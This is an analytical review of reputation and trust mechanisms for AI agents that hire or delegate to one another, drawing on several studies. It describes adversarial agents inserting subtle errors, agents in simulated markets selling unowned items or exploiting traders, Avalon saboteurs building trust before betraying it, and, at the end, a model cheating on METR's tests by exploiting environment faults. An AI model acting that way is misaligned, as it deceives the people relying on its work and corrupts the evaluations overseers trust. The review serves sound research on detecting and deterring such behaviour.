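*AgentCity* links every agent to a responsible person, who receives its rewards and penalties. Ruan and Zhang argue that if most owners are reasonable and each makes their own agent behave well, the system as a whole will serve human interests. The argument assumes that owners can control their agents. It also does not cover harm that no single owner causes, such as a failure that spreads through several agents because each relied on the previous one's work.

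Making the owner liable for damages has two advantages over a larger bond. The owner doesn't have to lock up money in advance, and the penalty can exceed the deposit. If an agent's owner can gain $100,000 by cheating but has an 80% chance of having to pay $150,000 in damages, the expected loss of $120,000 is enough to deter a profit-seeking owner without any deposit.

But the customer must be able to find the owner, prove the case and collect the money. If the agent belongs to a company with only $5,000 in assets, the expected loss falls to $4,000 and a bond has to provide almost all of the deterrence. A market could require a small bond from an owner with a verified identity and enough assets or insurance to cover a claim, and a much larger one from an owner nobody can identify.

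## Language-model teams that weight members by past performance

A delegator that can't collect a bond or find an agent's owner can still learn from experience which agents to rely on. Researchers have tested this with teams of language models that answer a series of questions together. Unlike agents that hire one another in simulated markets, these agents earn no money and have no deposit to lose. The experiments therefore test ways of selecting agents and provide little evidence about how to discipline them.

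### Claimed and actual reliability

A delegator that has never used an agent has only the agent's own description to judge it by. Under A2A and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools, an agent publishes a list of its skills. Other programs use the list to call the agent, but it has no field for how often the agent's answers are right. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) compares this to a market in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Buyers will pay only an average price, so good sellers earn nothing extra and either leave or lower their quality, which lowers the average again. An agent can overstate its ability without intending to deceive, because language models are poor judges of their own competence.

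Undetected errors accumulate when agents hire other agents. If a job passes through three agents that are each right 85% of the time, all three are right only 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 61% of the time. This assumes that their failures are unrelated, but Mittal points out that agents with similar training data and prompts tend to fail on the same inputs. The effect of shared failures depends on how the agents work together:

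| Three agents, each right 85% of the time | Failures never overlap | Unrelated failures | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, where all three must be right | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| Vote, where at least two must be right | 100% | 94% | 85% |

A chain of three agents completes more jobs when the agents fail on the same ones, because their errors then spoil one job instead of three. In a vote, shared failures remove the entire benefit of asking more than one agent. This is a serious problem for the teams described below, which combine their members' answers.

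As a remedy, Mittal proposes a "Trust Layer", software that sits between the caller and the existing protocols. An agent would publish its success rate with the evidence for it. For example, it might claim 91% on a named test with one version of its model, warn that accuracy falls on long texts, and set the claim to expire after 30 days. Customers or independent testers would check the claims with tasks whose answers they already know, and a lasting record would store the results of real jobs. Evidence would also expire whenever the agent's model changed, but this rule works only if the owner announces the change. An owner could secretly install a cheaper model, so customers would have to keep testing.

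The only test so far is a simulation without any language models. Its providers were right either 55% or 92% of the time, and each decided whether to pay for the higher quality. Almost none paid when their claims weren't checked. When faking a good claim cost 1.5 times what the provider gained from it, 58% paid for the higher quality, and customers got close to 92% reliability. Mittal presents the simulation as an illustration of his equations, which already imply the result.

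He also calculates that a chain of five agents would be right about 5% of the time without the layer and over 80% with it. Much of the difference comes from a check after each step, which only the second chain has. The check catches half of the errors, and the calculation apparently treats every caught error as corrected. Adding the same checks to the first chain, whose agents are less reliable, would raise its accuracy to 28%, while removing them from the second would lower its accuracy to 66%.

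### Learning a score from each question

*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) describes a team that learns, as it works, how much to rely on each member. A language model judges the work, whereas Sarmenta's credibility formula for volunteer computing relied on test jobs with known answers.

In the main experiments, five agents running on the same small model answer each question. Two try to answer correctly, and the other three have instructions to introduce subtle errors without revealing themselves. The agents exchange messages, and a coordinator, which the system assumes to be honest, combines their answers. The coordinator sees each agent's credibility score, which starts at a default such as 0.5. After each question, the score changes according to

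new score = old score × (1 + *η* × *C* × *r*).

Here *r* is the rating of the team's final answer, from −1 to 1, *C* is the agent's contribution to that answer, and *η* is the learning rate.

If the agents answer separately, the system calculates each agent's contribution, *C*, as a Shapley value, a standard way to divide the result of joint work. It adds the agent's answer to every possible combination of the others' answers and averages the change in the team's rating. This is impractical when agents talk to one another, because the system would have to repeat the whole conversation for each combination, so another model, GPT-4o mini, reads the conversation and assigns the contributions. The agents never see these numbers, and the attackers follow fixed instructions that don't tell them to game the score.

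The paper includes two worked questions, both of which the team got wrong, so *r* was −1:

| Agent | First question: contribution | Score before | Score after | Second question: contribution | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.4593 | 0.4617 | 0.00 | 0.4841 | 0.4940 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.4143 | 0.4143 | 0.00 | 0.3613 | 0.3686 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.4224 | 0.4225 | 0.40 | 0.4034 | 0.3951 |
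| 4 | 0.25 | 0.4711 | 0.4688 | 0.40 | 0.4561 | 0.4468 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.4655 | 0.4656 | 0.20 | 0.5139 | 0.5139 |

Some scores rose after a wrong answer, which the formula alone can't produce. The published scores fit if *η* is 0.1 and the program then rescales all five scores to keep their total constant. On the first question, agent 4's score becomes 0.4711 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.25) = 0.4593. The formula reduces the team's total from 2.233 to 2.188, so the program multiplies every score by 1.0204, which brings agent 4 to 0.4687. On the second question, agent 3 falls to 0.4034 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.40) = 0.3873, and rescaling by 1.0205 raises this to 0.3952. Agent 1 contributed nothing, so only the rescaling changes its score, which rises to 0.4940. These results match the published scores to within 0.0001.

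When the team fails, an agent loses credibility only if the judge gives it more than an average share of the blame. On both questions, Agent 5 gave the wrong answer that the team adopted, but it lost no credibility. Agent 4 lost the most, even though it had switched to the right answer by the end of the first question.

The scores also change slowly. For two honest agents to win a weighted vote against three attackers who agree with one another, their average weight must be more than 1.5 times the attackers' average, but the highest score in these examples is at most 1.42 times the lowest. At that stage, any benefit must come from attackers contradicting each other or from how the coordinator uses the scores.

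Ebrahimi and colleagues compared the team with one whose coordinator did not see the scores. With three attackers among five agents, and random links determining who talked to whom, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model behind the agents | School maths problems | Multiple-choice maths and statistics | Open research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 39.5% → 47.5% | 20.5% → 35.5% | 1% → 52% |
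| Mistral (7B) | 6% → 12% | 12% → 21% | 72% → 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 65% → 75.5% | 17.5% → 43% | 42% → 59% |

The scores helped in every case shown here, but not in all others. Mistral's result on the research questions fell by 7 points when the agents talked only to their neighbours in a chain ordered by credibility.

A simple majority vote is a more demanding comparison, and in a test on 100 questions it beat the credibility scores on the school maths problems. Ebrahimi and colleagues think the judge made more mistakes in assigning credit when the reasoning was complex. The scores beat voting on the multiple-choice questions, where their accuracy stayed at around 31% with one to four attackers among the five agents, while simpler methods never exceeded 24%. Even 31% is poor, because guessing among four options gives 25%.

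The system's performance depends on the judge. Replacing GPT-4o mini as judge with the 3-billion-parameter Llama model reduced Qwen's accuracy on the school maths problems by 54%. On 50 programming tasks, GPT-4o mini often accepted faulty code even though it had a reference solution and tests. A single Llama agent solved 32% of these tasks before communicating with the others, while the team with credibility scores solved 12% or 16%, depending on which agents communicated with each other. A better judge would help, but the researchers acknowledge that it might then be simpler to have the judge do the task.

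### Agents that adapt, coordinate or share a model

A score based on past work can't show that an agent has just changed its behaviour. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question about the centre of a circle. Seven honest agents give the correct answer, (3, −1), and three attackers with excellent records answer (3, 1). If each attacker has more than 2.33 times the weight of an honest agent, the wrong answer wins. Coordination makes this easier, because the attackers can combine their weight behind one false answer. They can also give different arguments for it, which makes them look independent.

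MiniRep therefore examines each answer before letting the agent's record count. It estimates the answer's quality from how well it agrees with the others and from the verdict of a verifier, a small language model trained to recognise correct answers. A separate detector looks for signs of manipulation, such as a false claim that everyone agrees. The agent's historical weight is then multiplied by

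exp(3 × (*q* − *q*₀) − 8 × *risk*),

where *q* is the quality of the answer and *q*₀ is the median quality for that question. If the detector flags an answer, its risk is at least 0.9 and the system also divides the weight by 100. A flagged answer of median quality thus keeps less than one hundred-thousandth of its normal weight, however good the agent's record is. The flag also limits the agent's influence for at least the next three tasks.

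The system also caps the combined weight of agents that share an underlying model, since they are likely to make the same mistakes. If *m* agents run on one model, the cap is the strongest member's weight multiplied by 1 + 0.15 × (√*m* − 1). Three equally weighted agents together count for at most 1.11 times as much as one, nine for 1.30 times, and a hundred for 2.35 times. MiniRep then selects seven of the team's ten answers and tries to include answers from at least three different models.

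This limit requires an accurate list of which agents share a model. Zhang and colleagues assume that a registry can supply this list, but under ERC-8004 the owner writes the agent's registration file and could list copies of one model under several names. The limit also treats different models as independent, although Kim and colleagues found that different models often choose the same wrong answer.

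The tests used ten agents, three of them malicious, and 100 tasks in each of three subjects. The researchers varied the mix of models, the choice of malicious agents and the attack, which gave 112 attack conditions per subject. They compared MiniRep with seven other methods, including a majority vote and several older reputation systems. With a mixed team on competition maths, MiniRep beat all seven rivals in all 28 conditions, four for each type of attack. Results for particular attacks in other settings varied more:

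| Attack | Task | Best rival | MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers search for the most damaging false answer | Labelling emotions | 35.8 | 33.0 |
| Attackers give different arguments for one false conclusion | Competition maths | 55 | 73 |
| An attacker changes one arithmetic operation | Labelling emotions | 34.0 | 34.9 |
| An attacker changes a limit or constant | Labelling emotions | 33.7 | 35.2 |
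| An attacker changes a limit or constant | Competition maths | 54 | 69 |
| Attackers behave well for 30 tasks, then always attack | Programming | 79.5 | 81.5 |
| Attackers behave well for 30 tasks, then a chosen few attack | Programming | 81 | 81 |

The last two rows average over four choices of malicious agents, and the best rival may differ between choices. The scores are percentages, with partial credit for the emotion labels. In the remaining type of attack, the malicious agents all submit the same randomly chosen false answer.

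The last two attacks are forms of build-then-defect, the problem MiniRep was meant to solve, but MiniRep beat the best rival by only two points under one attack and had no advantage under the other. Programming may be a poor test of reputation systems, because every method could run the examples included in each task and so reject some bad code without using reputation.

On competition maths, MiniRep averaged 62.0% under attack, compared with 54.4% for the best rival, Beta, a reputation system that counts good and bad results. The attacks lowered MiniRep's score by 4.8 points and Beta's by only 0.9, but MiniRep stayed ahead because its lead without attacks was much larger. That lead is probably due in large part to the verifier, which assessed the answers before MiniRep combined them. The rival reputation systems used the verifier's assessments only afterwards, to update their records. Giving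 every method the assessments in advance would show how much MiniRep's memory of past behaviour adds.

In the attack by a chosen few, the attackers had some inside information, because Zhang and colleagues selected the active ones according to MiniRep's current records. They then used the same selection against MiniRep's rivals. MiniRep also had advantages. The verifier and the manipulation detector had trained on five of the seven attacks. The detector can flag at most 30% of the agents on any task, which is exactly the share that was malicious, so if a fourth agent had joined the attack, at least one would have escaped the flag. Although the system is meant for agents that debate, the main tests replayed stored answers without debate, so the attackers had no chance to persuade honest agents.

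### Sending work to someone else

Giving an agent less weight is different from re-delegating its work. In both systems above, every agent still answers every question, so the team uses computation on answers it may ignore. If no agent has given a right answer, lowering a weight can't produce one, but a new delegatee might. Weights are also useful only when the results can be combined or compared, which is impossible if the task is to pay a supplier.

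Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to re-delegation in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*. They borrow from ad-hoc computer networks, in which devices pass messages along without a central controller and avoid unreliable neighbours. Each agent publishes a description of the work it handles and can revise that description as the task develops. When an agent finishes a step, the system compares the agent's message with these descriptions and selects up to three agents whose descriptions match it well. It then removes any that the sender distrusts and passes the work to the rest.

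Each agent decides which peers to distrust by keeping two numbers for each peer, *x* for bad results and *y* for good ones, both starting at 1. After each result from that peer, the agent multiplies both numbers by 0.9 and adds 1 to the appropriate one. It stops sending work to the peer when *x*/(*x* + *y*) reaches 0.7. For a new peer, this ratio starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.68 after one bad result and 0.77 after two, so the agent stops sending it work if its first two results are bad.

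An agent can also ask other agents about their experience with a peer. It accepts a report if it already trusts the witness or if the report is close enough to its own opinion of the peer, allowing for uncertainty in both. Accepted reports count for less than first-hand evidence, and the agent lowers its trust in witnesses whose reports differ too much from its own opinion. This makes false accusations harder, but it can also discredit an honest witness that is the first to notice a peer has turned bad.

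One example problem asks how far from home a driver ends up after his return trip includes two hours in standstill traffic. One agent sends the calculation of the return distance to two others. One of them, an attacker, assumes that the stationary car moves at 5 miles an hour, which would change the final answer from 45 miles to 35. The sender notices the error and uses the other agent's result. The team recovers because it gave the same calculation to two agents, not because it reassigned a failed task. Re-delegation applies only to later steps, which no longer go to a distrusted agent.

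The robustness test used 153 exam-style questions from many subjects, with up to five rounds of messages per question:

| Honest agents | Attackers | Accuracy without reputation | Accuracy with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 86.9% | 88.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 83.7% | 87.6% |
| 3 | 2 | 69.3% | 84.3% |
| 2 | 3 | 33.3% | 83.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 53.6% | 86.3% |

When three of the five agents were attackers, weighting agents by reputation raised accuracy by almost 50 points, while the best competing method scored 32%. In a competing design with a central controller, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 13.7% when the controller was the attacker.

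The attackers were easy to recognise, however. Li and colleagues created them by replacing an agent's role description with an instruction to lie. The attackers didn't build up a good record first or adapt to the scoring rule. The agents also judged each other with the same language model that produced the answers. Such a judge may catch deliberate lies but miss mistakes it would make itself. The first row of the table is consistent with this. When every agent was honest, reputation added just 1.3 points, or two more correct answers out of 153.

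The published procedure also resets every reputation at the start of a new question. This prevents an agent from building a good record on one question and exploiting it on the next, but it also prevents the team from learning from one question to the next. Li and colleagues suggest carrying reputations over in future versions, since a team is vulnerable until its members have gathered some evidence. With the current settings, however, a peer with a long clean record could then deliver twelve bad results in a row to an agent before that agent, judging only by first-hand evidence, stopped sending it work.

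Accuracy rose steadily as Li and colleagues added agents, but in a simple chain it fell. Running time stayed roughly stable because each message went to only a few recipients, while two competing methods that design the team's structure in advance needed over two hours for 20 agents. The largest team that faced attackers had ten members, and attackers may be harder to identify in larger teams. The number of opinions agents can form of one another grows from 20 in a team of five to 380 in a team of 20, but each agent exchanges only a few messages per question. Most agents in a large team would therefore know their peers mainly through other agents' reports, which are easier to falsify than direct experience.

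## Simulated markets in which AI agents hire one another

The agents in those teams earned nothing and could not turn down a job. Simulated markets add prices, payments and a choice of partners, so an agent can profit from good work or from cheating. Because the market runs in software, researchers can also check the work independently of the customer's opinion.

### One round in Diagon

*When Agent Markets Arrive* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes Diagon, a market of 25 AI agents. Five agents run on each of five small, cheap models: DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7 Flash, GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each agent also has a speciality, such as coding or data science, and has documents and scripts that help with tasks in that field.

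At the start of a round, every agent receives two tasks that it may not do itself and must post on the market. The other agents can see the task, the reward and how fully the poster has paid in the past. Interested agents submit sealed bids, each with a price and a short plan. The poster picks a winner based on price, plan and record, or rejects every bid. Unassigned tasks return to the market with a 15% higher reward.

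The winner chooses a cheap or an expensive version of Claude to do the job. The poster inspects the result and decides how much of the agreed price to pay, from 50% to 100%. That percentage goes into both parties' records, and anything below 95% counts as a dispute. Agents can trade regardless of their records and don't put up bonds, but a contractor that does bad work can lose up to half of the agreed price.

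Every six rounds, the program retires the poorest agent and adds a copy of the richest. The copy has the same model and speciality as the richest agent, but it starts with the retired agent's remaining money and an empty record.

### What trading added

The April 2026 version of the study compares three 24-round runs of this market with a setup in which agents did their own tasks. The program graded all the work with automatic tests.

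| | Market | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average wealth at the end | $166.00 | $50.50 |
| Average quality of work (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Tasks completed successfully | 59.3% | 49.7% |
| Inequality of wealth (Gini) | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Inequality of contracts (Gini) | 0.39 | 0.28 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one agent has everything. Trading made work more concentrated among the agents and money less concentrated.

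Much of the gain in wealth probably comes from a difference in the payment rules. According to the published profit formulas, a poster collects the full reward for a task even if the contractor's work fails, while an agent working alone collects the reward multiplied by its test score, which averaged 0.46. Paying the lone agents in full would have at least roughly doubled their income.

The same formulas weaken a poster's incentive to hire well. A poster loses nothing when the work is bad and can use the poor quality to justify paying less, so a poster that cared only about profit would take the lowest bid. In a real market, an incorrect contract summary would harm the customer who bought it.

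The improvement in quality is better evidence, since the tests measured quality directly. Specialisation is one likely cause, because the market let agents bid for work that suited them. The improvement may also partly reflect which tasks found contractors. The three runs issued 3,600 tasks but recorded only 1,957 transactions, so almost half apparently found no contractor in time, and those may have been the harder ones.

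Reputation might also have helped, but the experiment can't show it, because the version without a market removed bidding, the choice of contractor, discretionary payment and reputation all at once, and no run removed reputation alone. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) uses a design that could isolate the effect of reputation. It sets up markets of four experts and four customers over 16 rounds. In some of them, the program shuffles the experts' labels between rounds, so customers can't recognise anyone they have dealt with before. Those customers see only their own history, so the design tests trust between two parties. In Diagon, researchers could hide the shared record from half the markets and compare the test scores.

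### Whether payments measure quality

A payment record is attractive because paying less than the full price saves the poster money, while giving a bad star rating saves it nothing. But that also gives the poster a reason to mark good work down. Liu and colleagues compared what posters paid with what the tests found:

| Test score | Transactions | Average share of the price paid |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 718 | 59% |
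| Above zero but below half | 78 | 67% |
| Half or more, but not perfect | 358 | 87% |
| Perfect | 803 | 98% |

Quality accounts for 55% of the variation in payments, so an agent that always fails will end up with a much worse record than one that always succeeds. But posters mostly treated work as either good or bad, and within the lower half of the quality scores, payment and quality were barely related, with a correlation of 0.16.

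They also disputed some good work and paid for some poor work. Of the jobs that scored at least half, 14% ended in a dispute. The overall dispute rate was 42%, which implies that about one in six jobs that scored below half was paid in full or nearly in full. These error rates are moderate for a language model judging an unfamiliar agent's work, but they would make a record based on a few jobs unreliable.

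The error rate also depends on the poster's model. Posters running on GLM disputed 16.7% of adequate work, while those running on GPT disputed 2.0%. Two equally good contractors could therefore have different records because they worked for different posters. Contractors whose adequate work drew a dispute already had somewhat lower reputations on average. Some posters may have been harsher towards contractors with poor records, which would make an undeserved bad record harder to repair. The pattern could also arise because repeated unfair disputes lower a contractor's reputation.

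Each payment also enters both parties' records, so a poster that rightly pays half for useless work gets the same mark as one that cheats a good contractor. The paper even defines a single list for both of an agent's roles. If an agent does ten perfect jobs for full payment, but also hires ten contractors that fail and pays each of them half, its average is 75% and its dispute rate 50%, although it did nothing wrong. Separate records for paying and for working would avoid this.

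The penalty for bad work is also modest. On a $5 job, a contractor receives an average of $2.97 if it fails and $4.90 if its work is perfect. If doing the job properly costs more than $1.93 extra, the contractor earns more on that job by submitting rubbish, and only the loss of future business can deter it. Liu and colleagues found that agents with better records became richer, with a correlation of 0.44. This doesn't show that better records attracted customers, because a contractor that is paid a larger share of its price has both a better record and more money.

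Telling agents to be honest led to more disputes and lower payments. Liu and colleagues present this as a standard remedy that backfired, but the instruction may have made the records more accurate. Four in ten jobs scored below half, so an honest poster should dispute a lot of work. To settle the question, the study would have to report how many of the extra disputes were over good work.

### Replacing the poorest agents with copies of the richest

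Removing agents that have little money is a severe form of re-delegation, since all their future work goes to others. But the program selects for wealth, and an agent can get rich by underpaying its contractors or bidding cleverly. Selection therefore improves the work only if the agents that make the most money also do the best work.

In another run, Liu and colleagues replaced three agents every three rounds, and every outcome they tested became worse. They describe this as three times the normal pressure, but it is six times the normal turnover of one agent every six rounds. Each replacement was a copy that started without a record, so faster turnover also left posters with less information about the agents they could hire. In a longer, 48-round run, disputes increased after round 24, which they attribute to the agents becoming more alike as copies accumulated.

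Each of these variations ran only once. The three runs of the normal market gave similar results, with average wealth between $154 and $177, which makes a large effect from a single run more believable. However, the modified markets might vary more if repeated.

Showing agents which model family the others belonged to had the largest effect. It cut the share of trades between different families from 86% to 67%. With five agents in each family, choosing partners at random would give 83%, so the agents had ignored family until they could see it. Customers who delegate work need to know which agents share a model to avoid getting the same error twice, but in this experiment that information led agents to trade more within their own family.

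### BazaarBench: deals that complete and deals that go well

A simpler record would count the deals an agent has completed. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests what such a count would leave out. Its agents buy and sell second-hand goods rather than hire one another, but a buyer, like a delegator, has to judge whether a stranger will deliver what it promised.

The researchers ran three markets of 100 agents for 30 simulated days, one each on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 mini. Each agent had a personality, a few items taken from real eBay listings, and separate price limits for buying and selling. Agents could search, write listings, haggle, send descriptions of photos, arrange a meeting or delivery, and rate each other. The researchers instructed them to be truthful and to list only what they owned.

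Wang and colleagues define six types of failure:

| Failure | What the agent does | Attempted | Carried through |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, quality | Lists an item as being in better condition than it is | 21 | 2 |
| F2, unowned | Lists an item it does not have | 318 | 82 |
| F3, overcommitment | Promises one item to several buyers | 388 | 350 |
| F4, premature close | Confirms a deal before the inspection, meeting or delivery it depends on | 771 | 458 |
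| F5, privacy and payment | Shares or asks for personal details, or tries to pay or talk outside the platform | 2,889 | 133 |
| F6, unverified trust | Makes a claim about reputation that the platform's records don't support | 297 | 0 |

The counts are totals across the three markets. The researchers also track how far each failure gets. At stage S1, an agent considers the failure in its written reasoning. At S2 the agent attempts it, at S3 the listing or message becomes available to others, at S4 another agent responds, and at S5 the failure is carried through. Most attempts to share details or move off the platform stopped before S5, while nearly every double promise reached it.

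Stored inventory records answer most questions about ownership and condition. GPT-5 judged the failures that depend on messages, and people who rechecked 200 of its judgements agreed with 94% of them.

### What a record of completed deals would miss

In the three markets, 75% to 83% of agreed deals counted as completed, and 32% to 54% of agreed deals were both completed and linked to at least one failure. In every market, therefore, at least 39% of completed deals were linked to a failure that a simple count of completions would miss.

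Those completion rates are lower than the platform's own. A buyer that inspected an item before paying saw only the quality stored with the seller's listing, which almost always matched the seller's claim. Wang and colleagues therefore recalculated the results as if inspection had worked, cancelling deals in which a buyer had inspected an item that was missing or worse than described. This removed another 13% to 17% of agreed deals. Without this correction, the platform would have recorded at least 88% of agreed deals as completed.

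The share of completed deals with a failure is broader than a fraud rate because it includes mistakes, such as a seller forgetting to select the privacy option when sending a photo of a good phone. A narrower measure counts completed sales in which the item was missing or worse than the seller claimed, which happened in 491 of 3,207 agreed deals (15%).

Most of those cases involved an item that the seller had already sold to someone else. One agent sold a phone charger during the 30 days, then listed it again in a later continuation of the market, where three more buyers agreed to pay $10.67 each. The platform recorded all three sales as completed, so a record of completed deals would show four successes for one charger.

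The market's design made it easy to sell the same item twice. The platform didn't reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, and the seller's screen didn't label items already promised or sold. Blocking the second sale would probably prevent many of these failures without any reputation system.

Wang and colleagues also copied each market at day 30 and ran the copies for another week. In each copy, one of five models took over the same 20 agents, under ordinary instructions, under pressure to meet sales and buying targets, or with instructions to exploit other traders. The last condition shows how little a completion record might reveal:

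| | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to exploit others |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed deals the platform recorded as completed | 86% | 83% |
| Sellers' deals completed with a missing or overstated item | 15% | 33% |
| Agreed deals completed if inspection had worked | 70% | 56% |
| Simulated weekly earnings per agent | $20.19 | $32.80 |
| Earnings if inspection had worked | $17.65 | $18.18 |

The share of sellers' deals that involved a bad item more than doubled, while the completion rate fell by only three percentage points. The increase varied greatly between models. GPT-5.4's share rose from 14% to 55%, while GPT-5.4 mini's hardly changed.

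The last two rows suggest that dishonesty was profitable only because nobody could check the goods. With working inspection, the average gain from exploiting others falls to 53 cents a week, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the earnings figures depend on how the researchers treat items with implausibly high recorded costs, and including those costs makes even the original gain uncertain. The calculation also assumes that the agents' behaviour stays fixed, while real sellers might look for other ways to cheat once inspection improved.

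Deadlines had a milder effect. Attempts to promise one item to several buyers rose from 71 to 107, and every model made more of them. But the agents also made more deals, and the share of sellers' deals that completed with a bad item fell slightly, from 15% to 14%.

Wang and colleagues did not test whether ratings prevent any of this. Agents could rate each other and look up profiles in every run, so there is no market without ratings for comparison. No rule steered buyers away from sellers with bad records. The simulation also leaves out what happens after a buyer receives the goods or fails to receive them, so ratings had little chance to reflect what the buyer would have discovered. No other agent acted on any of the 297 unsupported claims about reputation, but that could be because buyers checked the claims or because they ignored reputation.

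### Saboteurs that behave well first

Neither market tested whether agents would build a good reputation and then exploit it. The model by Gatta and colleagues predicts that an agent may start to cheat once its reputation brings in enough business, but it contains no actual AI agents. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) provides some experimental evidence from 188 games of Avalon, a party game about hidden traitors, played by agents running on GPT-5.1.

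In the five-player version, three players are loyal and two are saboteurs who know each other. A leader proposes a team for each mission, and everyone discusses it and votes. If the team is approved, its members secretly choose success or failure, and one choice of failure makes the mission fail. The loyal side needs three successes out of five, but the saboteurs can still win after that by identifying Merlin, a loyal player who knows who the saboteurs are.

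Saboteurs have a reason to wait. Only two players go on the first mission, so if it fails, the loyal one knows that the other is a saboteur. Letting the mission succeed earns the saboteur a place on later, more important teams.

Ellawela varied how long the model reasoned before each decision:

| Reasoning effort | Average time per decision | Games in which saboteurs let early missions succeed |
|---|---|---|
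| Low | 7.5 seconds | 0 of 6 |
| Medium | 37.5 seconds | 5 of 6 |
| High | 107 seconds | 4 of 6 |

In the paper's headline comparison, the strategy appeared in 75% of games with medium or high effort and 36% with low effort. The low-effort figure comes from 27 of 76 five-player games, most of them from other parts of the study, so the model could use the strategy even with little reasoning. More reasoning seems to make the strategy more common, but the samples are tiny, and it was no more common at high effort than at medium. Ellawela doesn't report whether saboteurs that waited won more often.

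The games show that a language model can build trust in order to abuse it, but not that it would do so unprompted. Saboteurs are instructed to sabotage missions and, during discussion, to deceive others while appearing trustworthy. In the teams that weighted members by past performance, the researchers decided when a well-behaved attacker would start misbehaving. In these games the model decided, which is closer to what a market would face.

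### What players remembered about each other

In 128 of the games, players kept memories from one game to the next. After each game, the program revealed everyone's role, and each player wrote a short assessment of its own play and of every other player. Each player then entered the next game with its last three self-assessments and all its notes on the others.

Players used these notes. In 50 games with the same five players, Ellawela found 105 references to earlier games in the discussions. He also counted favourable words such as "trustworthy" and "reliable" in the notes from the first 20 games. In the remaining games, the two players who had received the most such words joined approved teams 150 times, 46% more than the 103 times for the two who had received the fewest. The difference was 38% excluding players' choices of themselves.

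This is some of the clearest evidence that AI agents will give more work to those with better reputations, though it compares only two players with two others. It also shows a risk of assigning work this way, because the reputations probably had little predictive value. All five players ran on the same model, and the program assigned roles at random each game, so loyalty in one game did not predict loyalty in the next. Players were far more likely to describe someone as "straightforward" after a loyal game, so being assigned loyal roles a few times by chance could have produced a good reputation.

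By game 35, some players were warning each other that relying on past games could mislead them if a trusted player had drawn a saboteur's role this time.

Ellawela also ran two matching sets of 60 games with five to ten players, one set with memory and one without. Saboteurs won 40 games when players had memories and 48 when they didn't. Memory may have helped the loyal side, though a difference of eight games could be chance. Roles changed every game, so any benefit more likely came from learning to play better than from knowing whom to trust.

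The roles were revealed after each game of Avalon, so every player learned exactly who had been a saboteur without having to investigate. In a real market, a company that receives a subtly wrong contract summary may never find out, and in Diagon about one in six bad jobs passed as acceptable. An agent that cheats quietly in a real market could therefore keep its good record for much longer than a saboteur in Avalon, who is exposed within an hour.

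### How far the simulations can stand in for deployment

Simulations are good for finding flaws in the rules. One charger sold four times shows that a platform shouldn't treat a completed sale as proof of delivery, and that flaw would exist whichever model the sellers used. Simulations can also be useful for comparing rules when researchers repeat the comparisons and change one thing at a time.

The rates are much less likely to apply in other settings. Wang and colleagues say their results do not estimate fraud on a live platform. They ran each combination of market, model and instructions once, and the three original markets differed in goods and trading histories as well as models. When they repeated individual decisions with identical inputs, 4% to 8% of the actions changed, and such differences could accumulate over a week of trading.

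The biggest omission in all of these simulations is an owner who can respond to a bad record by changing the agent's model or instructions, or by opening a new account. The simulations therefore provide little evidence on whether bonds or reputations would change what owners do.

Diagon comes closest to testing whether reputation disciplines agents, because each agent decides how good a worker to pay for. If agents with falling reputations responded by hiring better workers, that would be evidence of discipline, but Liu and colleagues don't report whether they did. The response would also have been harder to see in some runs, because the program could save time by reusing stored results for the same task, worker model and match of skills. It reused them regardless of how much reasoning the worker did, so an agent that paid for more careful work would have received no improvement in those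 cases.

A stronger experiment could use the same market but pay posters more when the work passed the tests, let contractors choose between cheap careless work and expensive careful work, and show the record in some markets while hiding it in others. Higher test scores in the markets with a visible record would be evidence of discipline only if contractors there also chose careful work more often.

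## Scores gamed by agents and by their owners

The researchers who built the simulated markets could compare an agent's record with the real quality of its work, which ordinary delegators can't do. Outsiders have, however, documented two cases in which a real score went wrong. In 2026, a model passed tests by breaking their rules, and in 2025, outsiders showed that developers had been testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Neither case involved choosing easy tasks or fabricating feedback, and in both an outside organisation ran the test.

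### One model, three results

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, summarises a model's ability as its 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines this as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from programming, machine learning and computer security, and METR times skilled professionals on most of them. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and the time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

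A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works. It also doesn't mean the model has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a new model from OpenAI, before its release. METR (2026), in *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*, reports a higher rate of detected cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same basic software. By cheating, METR means raising a score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden methods, when the model should have solved the task as intended. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these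 attempts:

| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

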